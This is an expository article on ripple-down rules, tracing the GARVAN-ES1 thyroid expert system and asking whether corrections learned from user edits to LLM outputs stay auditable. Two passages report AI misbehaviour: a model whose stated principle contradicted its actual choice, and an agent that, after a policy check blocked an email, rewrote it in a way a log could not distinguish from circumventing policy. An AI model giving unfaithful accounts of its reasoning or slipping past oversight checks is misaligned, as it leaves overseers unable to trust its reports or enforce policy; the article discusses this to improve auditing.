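# Ripple-down rules and learning from user edits to LLM outputs: does incremental correction stay auditable?

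## Expert systems, user edits and the problem of maintenance

Ripple-down rules are a method for correcting expert systems, which are programs that reach conclusions by applying rules taken from human experts. Paul Compton and R. Jansen devised the method in Australia in the late 1980s. When an expert system gets a case wrong, an expert adds an exception to the rule that produced the error, and the system stores the case with the new rule. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now learn from corrections too. Many of these are user edits, the changes a person makes to a model's output before using it. In both settings, correcting one output also affects outputs that nobody has looked at yet.

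### What an expert system is

Early AI programs often kept specialist knowledge inside ordinary code. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in a book about the medical program MYCIN, gives an example from DENDRAL, an early chemistry program. Its first version had a function called WEIGHT that returned 12 for carbon, so adding a new element or isotope meant rewriting the function. An expert system keeps the knowledge separate from the code that applies it, in a list of if-then statements called the rule base.

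*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a rule base for commenting on blood tests, contains this one, numbered 43600:

`IF htsh and not on_t4 THEN DIAGNOSIS("Elevated TSH suggestive of hypothyroidism")`

The pituitary gland releases the hormone TSH to stimulate the thyroid, and TSH rises when the thyroid makes too little hormone. The variable `on_t4` records whether the patient takes thyroxine, the usual replacement. The rule therefore suggests an underactive thyroid if TSH is high and the patient is not taking thyroxine. The neighbouring rule, 43500, covers patients who do take it, and for them a high TSH produces a comment that the dose looks too low.

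Other rules set both variables. An earlier rule labels any TSH value above 6 as high. Another sets `htsh` to true when TSH is high, the thyroxine measurements are missing and the remaining hormone, T3, is low or missing. Rule 500 sets `on_t4` by searching the doctor's note for words such as "thyroxin" or "replacement". A reader can follow the whole chain from the blood test result to the sentence on the report, and this was much of the appeal of expert systems. A doctor who doubted a comment could obtain the rules behind it on request.

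### GARVAN-ES1

GARVAN-ES1 was a program of this kind at the Garvan Institute, a medical research centre in Sydney. It added clinical comments to thyroid reports to help general practitioners manage their patients. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, repeats a 1986 assessment that it was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, and reports that it was maintained continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. According to Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, it produced about six thousand interpretations a year from some 650 rules covering sixty diagnoses, and had become difficult to maintain.

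*Thyroid Hormone Rules* is very probably a late copy of GARVAN-ES1. No program name appears in the file, but its diagnosis codes run up to sixty, and its variables, including unusual ones such as `query_t4` and `TSH_BORD`, match those Gaines and Compton print for GARVAN-ES1.

Compton, who maintained the program, recalls in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013) that the rule base doubled in size over four years while its accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7%. At six thousand reports a year, that is a drop from about 240 wrong comments to about 18. This was a real gain for patients, but it took as many new rules as the original rule base contained to correct roughly one report in twenty-seven. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites Compton's experience of a system that always needed one more essential change, and uses it to argue that a rule base may never stabilize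 even when its subject matter does not change.

The file shows the effects of repeated edits. Rule 22310, which concludes that a patient has an overactive thyroid, has grown to thirty tests in nested brackets. Rule 11400 appears twice, with the same conditions and the same comment. One clause of rule 10550 requires a measurement to be both missing and normal, which is impossible, though this does no harm because a neighbouring rule covers the patients it was presumably meant for. The word lists include "throxin", "thryoxin" and, for Graves' disease, "guaves" and "gaves", each presumably added after a doctor's typing error produced a wrong comment. Five rules carry the note "possibly wrong see ken", but the file doesn't record which patient raised the doubt or what Ken thought about it.

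A more serious problem than untidiness was that a change made for one patient could alter the comments for others. Gaines and Compton attribute this to interaction between rules. They describe it as a general problem of large rule bases, in which the rules look separate but changing one can affect how others work, and a small edit can have major effects.

For example, suppose a doctor's note reads "thyroxin ceased last year". Rule 500 finds the word "thyroxin" and sets `on_t4` to true, and rule 43500 then reports too low a dose for a patient who takes none. The obvious repair, deleting "thyroxin" from the word list, corrects this patient's comment. But other patients do take the drug, and for some of them that word was the only sign of it in the note. Their high TSH now triggers rule 43600, which suggests an untreated underactive thyroid. The deletion also affects other rules, because more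 than fifty in the file test `on_t4`, including rules about pregnancy, surgery and unrelated illness. A more careful maintainer might keep the word and make rule 500 ignore any note that contains "ceased", but the rule would then miss a patient whose note reads "on thyroxin, lithium ceased".

To catch such breakage, the maintainers kept the cases that had forced earlier changes and reran them after each new edit to see whether any conclusion had changed. This worked, at least for patients who resembled a stored case. But it did not help the maintainers find a repair that broke nothing, so they usually had to make another edit and run the cases again. By Gaines and Compton's figures, the work went at about two rules a day.

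### Experts justify their conclusions

Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, concluded from GARVAN-ES1 that asking the experts for better rules was hopeless. On their account, experts never report how they reached a decision. They justify it instead, and the justification varies markedly with the context that calls for it. The justification is accurate and adequate in that context, but problems arise when somebody takes it out of context, for instance by storing it as a rule for every patient.

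Suppose a patient has a high TSH and takes no thyroxine, and a pathologist comments that the result suggests an underactive thyroid. If a colleague asks why the comment doesn't suggest too low a dose of thyroxine, the pathologist will naturally answer that the patient takes none. If the colleague asks instead why the cause isn't an illness outside the thyroid, the pathologist will more likely point to the high TSH. Both answers are correct, but neither describes the pathologist's actual thinking, and the first would be a terrible rule by itself, since most people take no thyroxine.

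This went against the field's working assumption. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, write that most expert-system projects assumed the knowledge was already in the expert's head and the right interviewing technique would get it out. Builders knew that this process was slow, and *Knowledge Engineering* calls it a bottleneck, but they tended to blame the technique or the expert's lack of time. According to Richards, the Garvan team instead saw experts look at a case, make a recommendation and then, if prompted, name some features of the case that supported it.

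The claim that people never really explain how they reach a conclusion is a strong one to base on observations made while maintaining one program. It belongs to a wider school called situated cognition, which holds that people produce knowledge to fit the circumstances instead of fetching it from a store. Compton concedes that interest in situated cognition soon faded at the field's workshops, and quotes a remark by Menzies that one could argue philosophy has little relevance for people who build tools. Compton and Kang (2021) still maintain the claim in *Ripple-Down Rules*.

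A rival explanation for the trouble with GARVAN-ES1 does not depend on a theory of expertise. Deleting "thyroxin" would have done the same damage even if the pathologist had explained their own reasoning perfectly, because the damage came from fifty-odd rules sharing one variable. Programmers meet the same problem in any large piece of software.

The practical argument doesn't need the strong claim, only two weaker ones. The first is that an expert's reason for one case is dependable for that case but needs checking anywhere else, which the example of the patient without thyroxine strongly supports. The second is that people are better at telling two concrete cases apart than at stating general principles. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work to this effect, and Compton came to think the whole thesis was more usefully stated this way, as a claim about what people can do. Ripple-down rules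 rely on this ability. The expert says what distinguishes the new case from an old one, and the answer takes effect only where the existing rule has just failed.

### Where a language model can keep a correction

An LLM is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a passage piece by piece. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a rule base. The prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, and it can include the user's question, standing instructions and documents.

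A laboratory might have an LLM draft the comments on its thyroid reports. If a draft suggests an underactive thyroid, a pathologist who knows that the patient takes thyroxine might change it to say that the dose looks too low. To get the next such report right, the laboratory could keep the correction in any of three places.

Developers can store a correction in an LLM's weights by training the model on the corrected comment, alone or with thousands of others. The training changes a very large number of weights by tiny amounts. The model may well do better on similar reports, but no single weight represents the correction, and nobody can read it in the model as they could read rule 43600.

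The laboratory can also write the correction as text and include it in every prompt, such as "If the patient takes thyroxine, consider too low a dose before suggesting an underactive thyroid." Anyone can read or delete that sentence, but its effect on a given report is harder to predict because it depends on the model's weights and everything else in the prompt. The model may ignore the sentence or apply it to patients for whom the pathologist never intended it.

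The laboratory can instead leave the model alone and write separate code that acts on the output. For example, a short program can check the patient's record for thyroxine and replace the comment if the drug is listed. Such code always does the same thing given the same record and draft. But it can act only on conditions that somebody has managed to express as a test, and "the patient takes thyroxine" is much easier to test for than "the tone is too blunt".

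Researchers were already using ripple-down rules in this last way before LLMs existed. *Paul Compton's home page* describes them as a kind of wrapper around another system and lists a 2009 project on detecting duplicate invoices as an example. The other system's conclusion stands by default, and a rule overrides it where an expert has found it wrong. That system can be a product of machine learning or anything else that processes a case.

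### Why developers want user edits

Whichever place developers choose, they need a supply of corrections, which are normally expensive. The standard method is to pay people to label or rank examples, which is dull work. Richards notes that people who label cases by hand in advance make mistakes and contradict themselves because they tire or forget. She sees an advantage in ripple-down rules because experts produce the labels as part of their ordinary work.

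User edits have the same attraction, for far more people. Somebody who asks an LLM to draft a letter and then rewrites the second paragraph wants a letter they can send and isn't trying to teach the model anything. They would make the change even if nobody recorded it, and they have a reason to get it right because they will sign the letter. The edit also contains more information than a thumbs-down, because it includes the wording they preferred. Compton anticipated something like this use in *Ripple Down Rules*, a web summary, suggesting that incremental correction would matter even more for systems built around personal or business preferences than for the expert systems it came from.

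An expert who adds a ripple-down rule has to name the features of the case that justify the new conclusion. The letter-writer edits the draft without giving a reason, so the software has to infer any general lesson and may infer the wrong one.

After a few months of this, a system may hold thousands of corrections in its weights, prompt, code or some mixture of them. GARVAN-ES1's maintainers could at least consult Ken, but the people who made these corrections may have forgotten why or changed jobs. The question is whether, as corrections accumulate, a person can still inspect what the system has learned, trace it to the correction it came from, and tell what it changes.

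## What makes a record of corrections auditable

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit, roughly, as an independent, evidence-based check of whether something meets a standard set beforehand. It calls an AI system auditable if the system's design and documentation make such a check possible. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica compared the program's scores with what defendants went on to do, without seeing the formula, and found it biased against defendants of colour. But an audit of outputs alone can't show which part of the system to change, and the owners of a system with thousands of stored corrections need to know that.

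*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is about LLM agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending emails or querying databases. It argues that an auditor must establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. These requirements concern a system's past actions, but a record of corrections must also show what the system has learned and what it will do next.

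"The record" here means the learned specification, which is whatever a system has stored from corrections to govern its later outputs, plus any notes on where it came from. The inspector may be a regulator, a new employee or the person who made the corrections in the first place. No official standard contains the following list, though published frameworks supply parts of it. A record is auditable to the extent that an inspector can answer these questions:

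1. What does the record contain now?
2. Does the record govern what the system does (fidelity)?
3. Which correction produced each entry (provenance)?
4. Which entries produced this output?
5. What else did a change alter?
6. Can somebody who has read the whole record predict how the system will treat a new case?

### What the questions demand

If the laboratory whose LLM drafts thyroid comments stores its pathologists' corrections, an inspector who wants to know what the record contains needs the current version, not just a list of two hundred edits. They also need the old versions, because assessing a complaint about a comment from March requires the entries that were in force then.

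They also need some assurance that nobody has secretly rewritten either. Nian and colleagues grade this protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can alter an entry undetected. An append-only record prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. In a hash-chained record, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering one breaks the links that follow. Digital signatures give the strongest protection, because outsiders can check them without relying on the laboratory's own system. A tool by members of the same group screens each action an agent takes and signs a record of it with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason to omit signatures.

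Fidelity is the degree to which the stored specification describes what the system does. A program that executes its stored rules is faithful almost automatically. To check a sentence in a prompt, the laboratory has to draft comments for the same patients with and without it and compare them. Fidelity is also lower when every entry works but much of the behaviour comes from elsewhere, such as the model's weights. A faithful system can still be wrong. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves that a certain design of agent system always keeps to its declared limits, but acknowledges that the system will also enforce a badly specified limit.

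Provenance means the record of which correction, by whom and when, led to an entry. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns how hard to grip a glass cup. The software stores the lesson as a database row, with a recommended force of 25 newtons, a confidence of 0.83, a count of fifteen observations and a pointer to supporting evidence. Anyone who doubts the figure can go back to the attempts. The paper's own diagram lists three failures at 5 newtons, one at 15 and twelve successes at 25, which makes sixteen attempts rather than fifteen, a trivial slip that nobody could have caught from the row alone.

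Software can attach a date and a user name to a correction automatically, but a person has to supply the reason. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes automatic records from those that need human input, such as the message a programmer writes to explain a change. The GARVAN-ES1 note "possibly wrong see ken" flagged a possible error without explaining it. The paper's survey of 100 practitioners also found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping that others had imposed on them, so a laboratory that demands a reason for every edit may meet similar resistance. Even complete provenance doesn't settle whether a correction was right, a point that *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes about actions traced through software records.

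Working out which entries produced an output is harder than it looks, even with plain rules. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes an ordered list in which the second rule fires because its three conditions hold. Those conditions don't fully explain the result, because the first rule would have taken precedence if it had applied. Similarly, if the first rule in a thyroid list dealt with pregnant patients, a full explanation of a later rule's comment would have to include "not pregnant" as well as "high TSH and no thyroxine".

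The difficulty is far greater with a prompt. If it holds forty stored sentences, the model receives all forty every time, and a copy of the prompt doesn't show which of them affected the output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log how retrieved information influenced an agent's decisions. That is sensible, but a program can't record influence directly, as it can a time or a file name.

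An inspector must check what else a change altered, because even deleting "thyroxin" from a word list, as described earlier, affected more than fifty rules. Entries that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Sterling imagines a budget of $100,000 and two agents, one free to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. A change may also affect other systems. For example, a changed comment might cause another program to send a reminder letter. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose tracking the flow of data between connected systems to make them more accountable. Within the laboratory, rerunning stored cases after each change, as GARVAN-ES1's maintainers did, reveals some of the change's effects.

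Prediction is the most demanding of the six. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict kind of transparency called simulatability: a person can contemplate the whole model at once and work through its calculations in reasonable time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a way to measure something close to this. They devised it to test explanations, but it would suit a record equally well. Observers predict the system's answers to new cases, first without the record and then with it, and the score is

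gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 80% of comments correctly without the record and 90% with it, the gain is 0.5 because the record halved their errors. The gain is zero if the record didn't help and negative if readers made more errors with it.

### Logging, explanation, reproducibility and interpretability

A log is auditable only if it records the information needed to check compliance. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval to send it. If the log contains only the database query and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the message was routine or a way around the policy. They also prove that if a policy test needs a piece of information that no relevant entry contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system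 complied, however many events it holds. A laboratory that kept every comment but never recorded which version of its rules was in force would have this problem.

Logging everything does not solve the problem either. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can make a system opaque. They want organisations to choose records that let people review both individual decisions and the whole process.

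An explanation after the fact is different, because the LLM produces it only when the laboratory asks why it wrote a comment. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Mayne and colleagues tested how far such explanations can be trusted. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since overtaken by newer ones. Each model judged a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in at most two features. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations improved these predictions by 11% to 37%. They helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. They also helped human participants, though how much depended on how the researchers constructed the test cases.

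So these explanations are informative, but between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed procedure for auditing agents, ranks an agent's own account of itself lowest on its scale of evidence. A pathologist who crosses out a bad entry in a working record also changes the next comment, but crossing out a bad explanation does not, because the LLM writes a new one for each output.

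Reproducibility means that the same inputs give the same result. Qin and colleagues emphasize that anyone can recompute their robot's stored facts from the original events and get byte-identical data. They postponed a version that uses an LLM because its variable output would complicate an audit. Yet a neural network with fixed settings can return the same mistaken comment repeatedly without anyone learning why. Reproducibility is most useful for identifying what a change altered. If drafts vary from run to run, the laboratory needs many runs to separate the effect of a new entry from chance.

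Interpretability research on neural networks tries to work out what the weights compute. This would help an inspector see what governs an output, but not trace it to Dr Lee's correction in May. Conversely, if a laboratory adds a few readable rules that override an opaque model's outputs, an inspector can audit those rules without understanding the model. Verma and colleagues therefore treat auditability as separate from transparency and explainability, though they grant that both help.

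### Three hard examples

If the laboratory trained its LLM on every corrected comment, it could log every resulting change to the weights with the pathologist's name, the date and the report. This log would be complete, with excellent provenance and perfect fidelity, because the weights produce the comments. But if the model has eight billion weights and each of a thousand corrections changes all of them, the log would hold eight trillion numbers. Nobody could read from it what the system has learned, which updates produced a given comment or what comment the next patient will get. The laboratory could still look for side effects by running the old and new weights on stored reports and comparing the results. That test is useful, but it doesn't need the log if both versions of the model were saved.

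Suppose the laboratory keeps a page headed "What the system has learned", with a dated correction beside every line, but the page has no effect on the model's outputs. The page meets the requirements for contents and provenance but not for fidelity. That makes the rest of it dangerous, because an inspector would form confident but false expectations of the model and would be better off without the page.

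Mayne and colleagues found a small-scale version of this in GPT-5.2. In one of their moral dilemmas, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model stayed on course, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. The stated principle was clear, but anyone relying on it would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

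Removing a line and checking whether the output changes can show that a page of corrections has no effect, provided the test cases include ones the line applies to. For example, a line about pregnancy will seem to have no effect if it is tested only on men.

The last example is a rule base with thousands of rules, as some in routine use have. Suppose every rule is clear, dated and linked to its correction, and the program executes them exactly. An inspector can read any entry, find its source and trace how the program reached a particular comment, but can't hold the whole rule base in mind. Lipton argues on these grounds that rules are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

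A doctor who disputes a comment in one report needs to see only the path that case took through the rules. As Lipton notes, a decision tree can grow much faster than the path a single case takes through it. Someone who must approve the system before it goes into use needs to know how it will handle future patients, and readable rules are not enough for that. Search tools can help, for example by listing every rule that mentions both thyroxine and pregnancy, but the inspector has to think of running that search. Such a rule base is therefore auditable one decision at a time, but much less so as a whole.

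### The legal duty under Article 12

The European Union's AI Act is making some record-keeping a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires such a system to be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, with traceability that suits its purpose. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", monitor it after its release, and monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

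Article 12 sets a low bar for a record of corrections. A log that met it would help to establish what the system did on a given day, but the article does not mention corrections or require that anyone be able to read what a system has learned from them. A correction would matter if it amounted to a substantial modification. However, the Act's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, covers only changes that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If a provider declared from the start that its product learns from edits, a pathologist rewriting a comment would presumably not count as a substantial modification each time.

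*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) interprets the duty more strictly. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work, and proposes recording human checks, repairs and who was responsible for the final decision. A log of repairs would capture many corrections, but regulators do not have to adopt the paper's interpretation.

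The duty in Article 12 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable and took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit assessment. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to products covered by existing EU safety law. A thyroid-reporting program would probably fall into this second group if regulators treated it as a medical device. Lacking a neural network would not exempt it, because the regulation's list of technologies for assessment bodies includes expert systems.

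High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their designs later change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Small daily corrections could move a system far from its original design without any single change looking significant.

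## How ripple-down rules record a correction

GARVAN-ES1's maintainers learned what an edit had broken only by rerunning their stored cases afterwards. Ripple-down rules instead limit in advance which cases an edit can affect. One form of the method gives each case a single conclusion, and a later form allows several. Both are simple, though Compton remarks that people often assume the method must be doing something more complex.

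### Reaching a single conclusion

The rules form a tree. Rule 0, at the top, is the default. It has no condition, so it applies to every case, and its conclusion is normally the most common one, such as "no thyroid disorder". Every other rule has a condition, a conclusion and up to two branches. The next rule to test is on the "except" branch if the condition is true and on the "if-not" branch if it is false.

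To process a case, the program follows these steps:

1. Start at rule 0.
2. Test the current rule. If it is true, note its conclusion in place of any noted earlier and take the except branch. If it is false, take the if-not branch.
3. If there is no such branch, stop and return the conclusion noted last.

The answer comes from the last true rule on the path, which may not be the last rule tested.

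If the answer is wrong, the expert states the right conclusion. The program then shows them the new case next to the cornerstone case, which is the stored case that prompted the rule that gave the wrong answer. The expert picks a condition that is true of the new case and false of the cornerstone case. The program builds a rule from the condition and the conclusion, adds it at the end of the path the new case took, and stores the new case as the new rule's cornerstone case.

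The last rule tested determines where the new rule goes, so the expert doesn't choose the position. According to lecture notes from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), the new rule goes on the last rule's except branch if that rule was true, and on its if-not branch if it was false.

### Three corrections to a thyroid rule base

Suppose a laboratory starts with only rule 0, so every report reads "no thyroid disorder". Each case records the patient's TSH, their T4 (the level of thyroxine in the blood), whether they take thyroxine tablets, and whether they are in hospital with another illness. The laboratory treats a TSH above 6 as high and a T4 below 10 as low.

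Ann has a TSH of 14 and a T4 of 7. She takes no thyroxine and is not in hospital. The pathologist changes her comment to "suggests an underactive thyroid". Rule 0 has no cornerstone case, so any condition that is true of Ann will do, and the pathologist picks "TSH above 6". This condition and the new comment become rule 1.

Bill takes thyroxine and has a TSH of 12 and a T4 of 9. Rule 1 suggests an underactive thyroid, but the pathologist wants "thyroxine dose looks too low" instead. Bill's case differs from Ann's in TSH, T4 and thyroxine use. The pathologist picks thyroxine use, and the program adds rule 2 on the except branch of rule 1.

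Carol has a TSH of 9 and a T4 of 12. She takes no thyroxine and is in hospital with pneumonia. Rule 1 is true for her and rule 2 is false, so her report also suggests an underactive thyroid. The pathologist suspects that the pneumonia has temporarily raised her TSH and wants the report to say "repeat the test after recovery". The new rule goes on the if-not branch of rule 2, the last rule tested. Carol's wrong comment came from rule 1, so the program compares her with Ann rather than Bill. Ann was not in hospital, so "in hospital" becomes the condition of rule 3.

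The tree now looks like this, with each cornerstone case in brackets:

```
Rule 0: always -> no thyroid disorder
  except   Rule 1: TSH above 6 -> underactive thyroid  (Ann)
    except   Rule 2: takes thyroxine -> dose too low  (Bill)
      if-not   Rule 3: in hospital -> repeat after recovery  (Carol)
```

| Rule | Stored case | Full condition under which the rule's comment appears |
|---|---|---|
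| 0 | None | TSH is 6 or below |
| 1 | Ann: TSH 14, T4 7, no thyroxine, not in hospital | TSH is above 6, the patient takes no thyroxine and is not in hospital |
| 2 | Bill: TSH 12, T4 9, takes thyroxine, not in hospital | TSH is above 6 and the patient takes thyroxine |
| 3 | Carol: TSH 9, T4 12, no thyroxine, in hospital | TSH is above 6, the patient takes no thyroxine and is in hospital |

Rule 3's own condition is that the patient is an inpatient, but its comment appears only for inpatients with a high TSH who take no thyroxine. Richards therefore wants an explanation of a conclusion to include every condition on the path, with a "not" before those that were false. The full conditions in the table never overlap, and together they cover every possible patient, so each comment comes from exactly one rule.

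The ripple-down rules library for the programming language Logtalk can report the path automatically, listing each rule it tested, whether the rule was true and whether it supplied the final conclusion. Each correction creates a new rule base and leaves the old one unchanged, so an inspector can rerun a case on the version in use at the time.

Comparison with a cornerstone case does not ensure that the expert's condition makes sense. For numerical differences, UNSW's notes suggest a threshold halfway between the two cases, such as "age over 30" for patients aged 20 and 40. For Bill's TSH of 12 and Ann's of 14, the condition would be "TSH below 13", which the program would accept because it is true of Bill and false of Ann. The program would then report that every patient with a TSH between 6 and 13 was on too low a dose of thyroxine, including patients who take none.

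The expert had the same freedom in the real thyroid system. Gaines and Compton print two cases from Compton's reconstruction of GARVAN-ES1 as ripple-down rules. Both patients were women with a high TSH and a low T3, and their records differed in only four of 32 features. The expert chose the feature that recorded whether the patient was sick. Another apparently recorded whether the referring doctor had left a comment, and a rule based on that would also have passed the check.

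### Why one comparison is enough

A new rule sits at the end of a path, so a case reaches it only by following that whole path. Every such case was already getting its conclusion from the faulty rule, so the new rule can change conclusions only for cases that the faulty rule decided. For example, rule 3 can't change Bill's comment, because his path branches off at rule 2.

Only one stored case needs checking, because each stored case gets its conclusion from the rule it prompted. Ann's case came under rule 1 when the pathologist created that rule. Rules 2 and 3 could have overridden rule 1 for her case, but the pathologist had to choose conditions that were false of Ann. Bill's case stays under rule 2 and Carol's under rule 3 for the same reason. So if rule 1 fails again, a further exception could affect only Ann's stored case, however many rules the tree holds.

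This reasoning doesn't cover rule 0, which has no cornerstone case. In the thyroid data that Kang and colleagues used, the default conclusion was right for 77.3% of cases. A new exception to rule 0 can therefore take cases from the largest group of patients, with no stored case to compare them against. The laboratory could store some ordinary reports with rule 0 to help prevent this.

The expert would then have several old cases to distinguish from the new one. Gaines and Compton point out that the expert can always do this by combining conditions, as long as the new case differs from each old case in some feature. They also allow the expert to let some old cases fall under the new rule and then add another rule that restores the conclusion for those cases.

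No condition can distinguish the new case from a stored one if the two match in every recorded feature. The expert must then find missing data, add a feature that tells them apart or accept that either conclusion could be right. Even when some recorded features differ, a missing feature may force the expert to write a condition that leaves out the reason for the correction. If the laboratory hadn't recorded whether patients were in hospital, the pathologist could have told Carol from Ann only by their TSH and T4, not by the illness that prompted the correction.

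### Several conclusions for one case

Dev has a TSH of 11 and a T4 of 9, takes thyroxine and is in hospital. The tree gives the comment that his dose looks too low, and the program never tests rule 3. The pathologist wants both that comment and the advice to repeat the test. They could write a rule that gives both as a single conclusion, but Richards objects that the explanation would no longer show which features led to which part. Other combinations would also need their own rules.

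Kang, Compton and Preston introduced multiple-classification ripple-down rules in 1995 for cases that need more than one conclusion. This form has no if-not branches, and a rule can have any number of exceptions. The program tests all the top-level rules, then all the exceptions to each rule that was true, and repeats this until no further exceptions are true. It returns the conclusion of the last true rule on each path. In one of their examples, a case follows four paths but gets three conclusions because two paths end in the same one.

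In the thyroid example, rules 2 and 3 become exceptions to rule 1, and the program tests both. Dev meets the conditions of both, so he gets both comments without anyone adding a rule.

An expert can correct such a system by adding a missing conclusion, replacing a wrong one or removing one. To remove a conclusion, they use a stopping rule, which is an exception with a blank conclusion. Suppose the pathologist decides it is too early to comment on Dev's dose while he is ill. A stopping rule under rule 2, with the condition "in hospital", removes that comment and keeps the advice to repeat the test. Bill was not in hospital, so his comment stays. The program stores Dev's case with the stopping rule. It also stores the case with rule 3, which produced the correct advice to repeat the test, so that later exceptions to rule 3 cannot change that advice for him.

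When the right conclusion is a new one, the expert can either attach it as an exception to the rule that failed, or stop the old conclusion and add a new rule at the top level. Preston, Compton and colleagues, in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, say the choice matters little in practice. If the expert puts a rule too deep in the tree, a case that the rule should cover but that doesn't reach it will soon turn up, and the expert can then add a more general rule.

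One correction may also require several new rules. Preston and colleagues describe a demonstration program that gives advice about the weather. On a hot day with high rainfall, it recommends a raincoat, but the expert prefers shorts and an umbrella. To fix this, the expert writes two rules to add the new advice and a stopping rule to block the raincoat recommendation.

Sometimes the expert has to make the same correction in more than one place. Richards describes an animal classifier with two rules for frogs, one for animals that croak and one for animals that eat flies. A toad that croaks and eats flies triggers both rules, so each rule needs an exception. Commercial versions let the expert write the first exception and then copy it wherever the same error would occur. This saves work, but anyone who later wants to undo the correction has to find every copy, which is much easier if the software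 has recorded them as one correction.

Checking takes more work in this form because any case can reach a new top-level rule. The expert must distinguish the new case from every stored case that would wrongly get the new conclusion, and a single feature may not be enough. Suppose the new patient is pregnant and takes no thyroxine, one stored patient is pregnant and takes thyroxine, and another is not pregnant and takes none. Neither feature alone distinguishes the new patient from both stored patients, but the two together do.

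Kang and colleagues have the program lead the expert through this one case at a time. The program shows a stored case, and the expert picks a condition that excludes it. The program then drops every stored case that the condition excludes and shows another, if any remain. Each choice adds a condition to the rule, and the process ends when no unwanted case satisfies all the conditions. Stored cases that already have the new conclusion may satisfy the rule, because it does not change their conclusion.

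In simulations by Kang and colleagues, adding a rule took few comparisons even with many cases stored. Their simulated experts were programs that chose conditions with the help of a separate, machine-learned rule base. The researchers deliberately put all new conclusions at the top level, where the most cases had to be excluded. On average, the simulated experts needed two to six comparisons per rule on the thyroid data, two to four on chess positions and three to five on noughts and crosses. Another simulated expert, which picked conditions at random, never needed more than 19. Most conditions evidently exclude many stored cases at once.

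### The guarantee and its premises

In both forms, a correction that passes the check gives the new case the right conclusion and leaves every stored case's conclusion unchanged. In symbols, K′(s) = K(s) for every stored case s, where K is the rule base before the correction and K′ is the rule base after it.

This lets an inspector see, before a change takes effect, some of what else it would alter. GARVAN-ES1's maintainers had no reliable way to find a repair that damaged none of their stored cases. With ripple-down rules, such a repair exists whenever the new case differs in at least one recorded feature from each case it must be distinguished from.

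The guarantee depends on four premises, one of which is that cases have fixed attributes. The laboratory's program stores Bill's case with the entry "takes thyroxine: yes". If somebody then deletes a word from the list the program uses to identify who takes thyroxine, Bill's stored case still passes every check, but a new patient with an identical doctor's note may get a different comment. Adding a new attribute is much safer, because no existing rule uses it.

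Experts can often correct a rule without changing the definitions it uses. Preston and colleagues give the example of a rule that applies when TSH is "high", defined as above 6, but gives the wrong conclusion for a borderline patient with a TSH of 6.5. The expert adds an exception with a threshold of 8, so that the new conclusion covers only the range from 6 to 8. Other rules that use "high" work as before.

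Conditions must also be deterministic tests, which always give the same result for the same case. "TSH above 6" is deterministic, and a test on text can be too. Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2015), in *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering*, use patterns of Vietnamese words and word classes as conditions for analysing questions. If a test could be false of Ann's case today and true tomorrow, checking it once would not protect her comment. A language model's judgement that a letter is "too blunt" may vary in this way.

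Another premise is that the expert supplies the condition. A randomly chosen condition that passed the check would protect the stored cases just as well, but an expert can choose one that is likely to be right for future patients too. Both "takes thyroxine" and "TSH below 13" pass the check, so a program that chose between them without medical knowledge could satisfy the guarantee and still make the reports worse.

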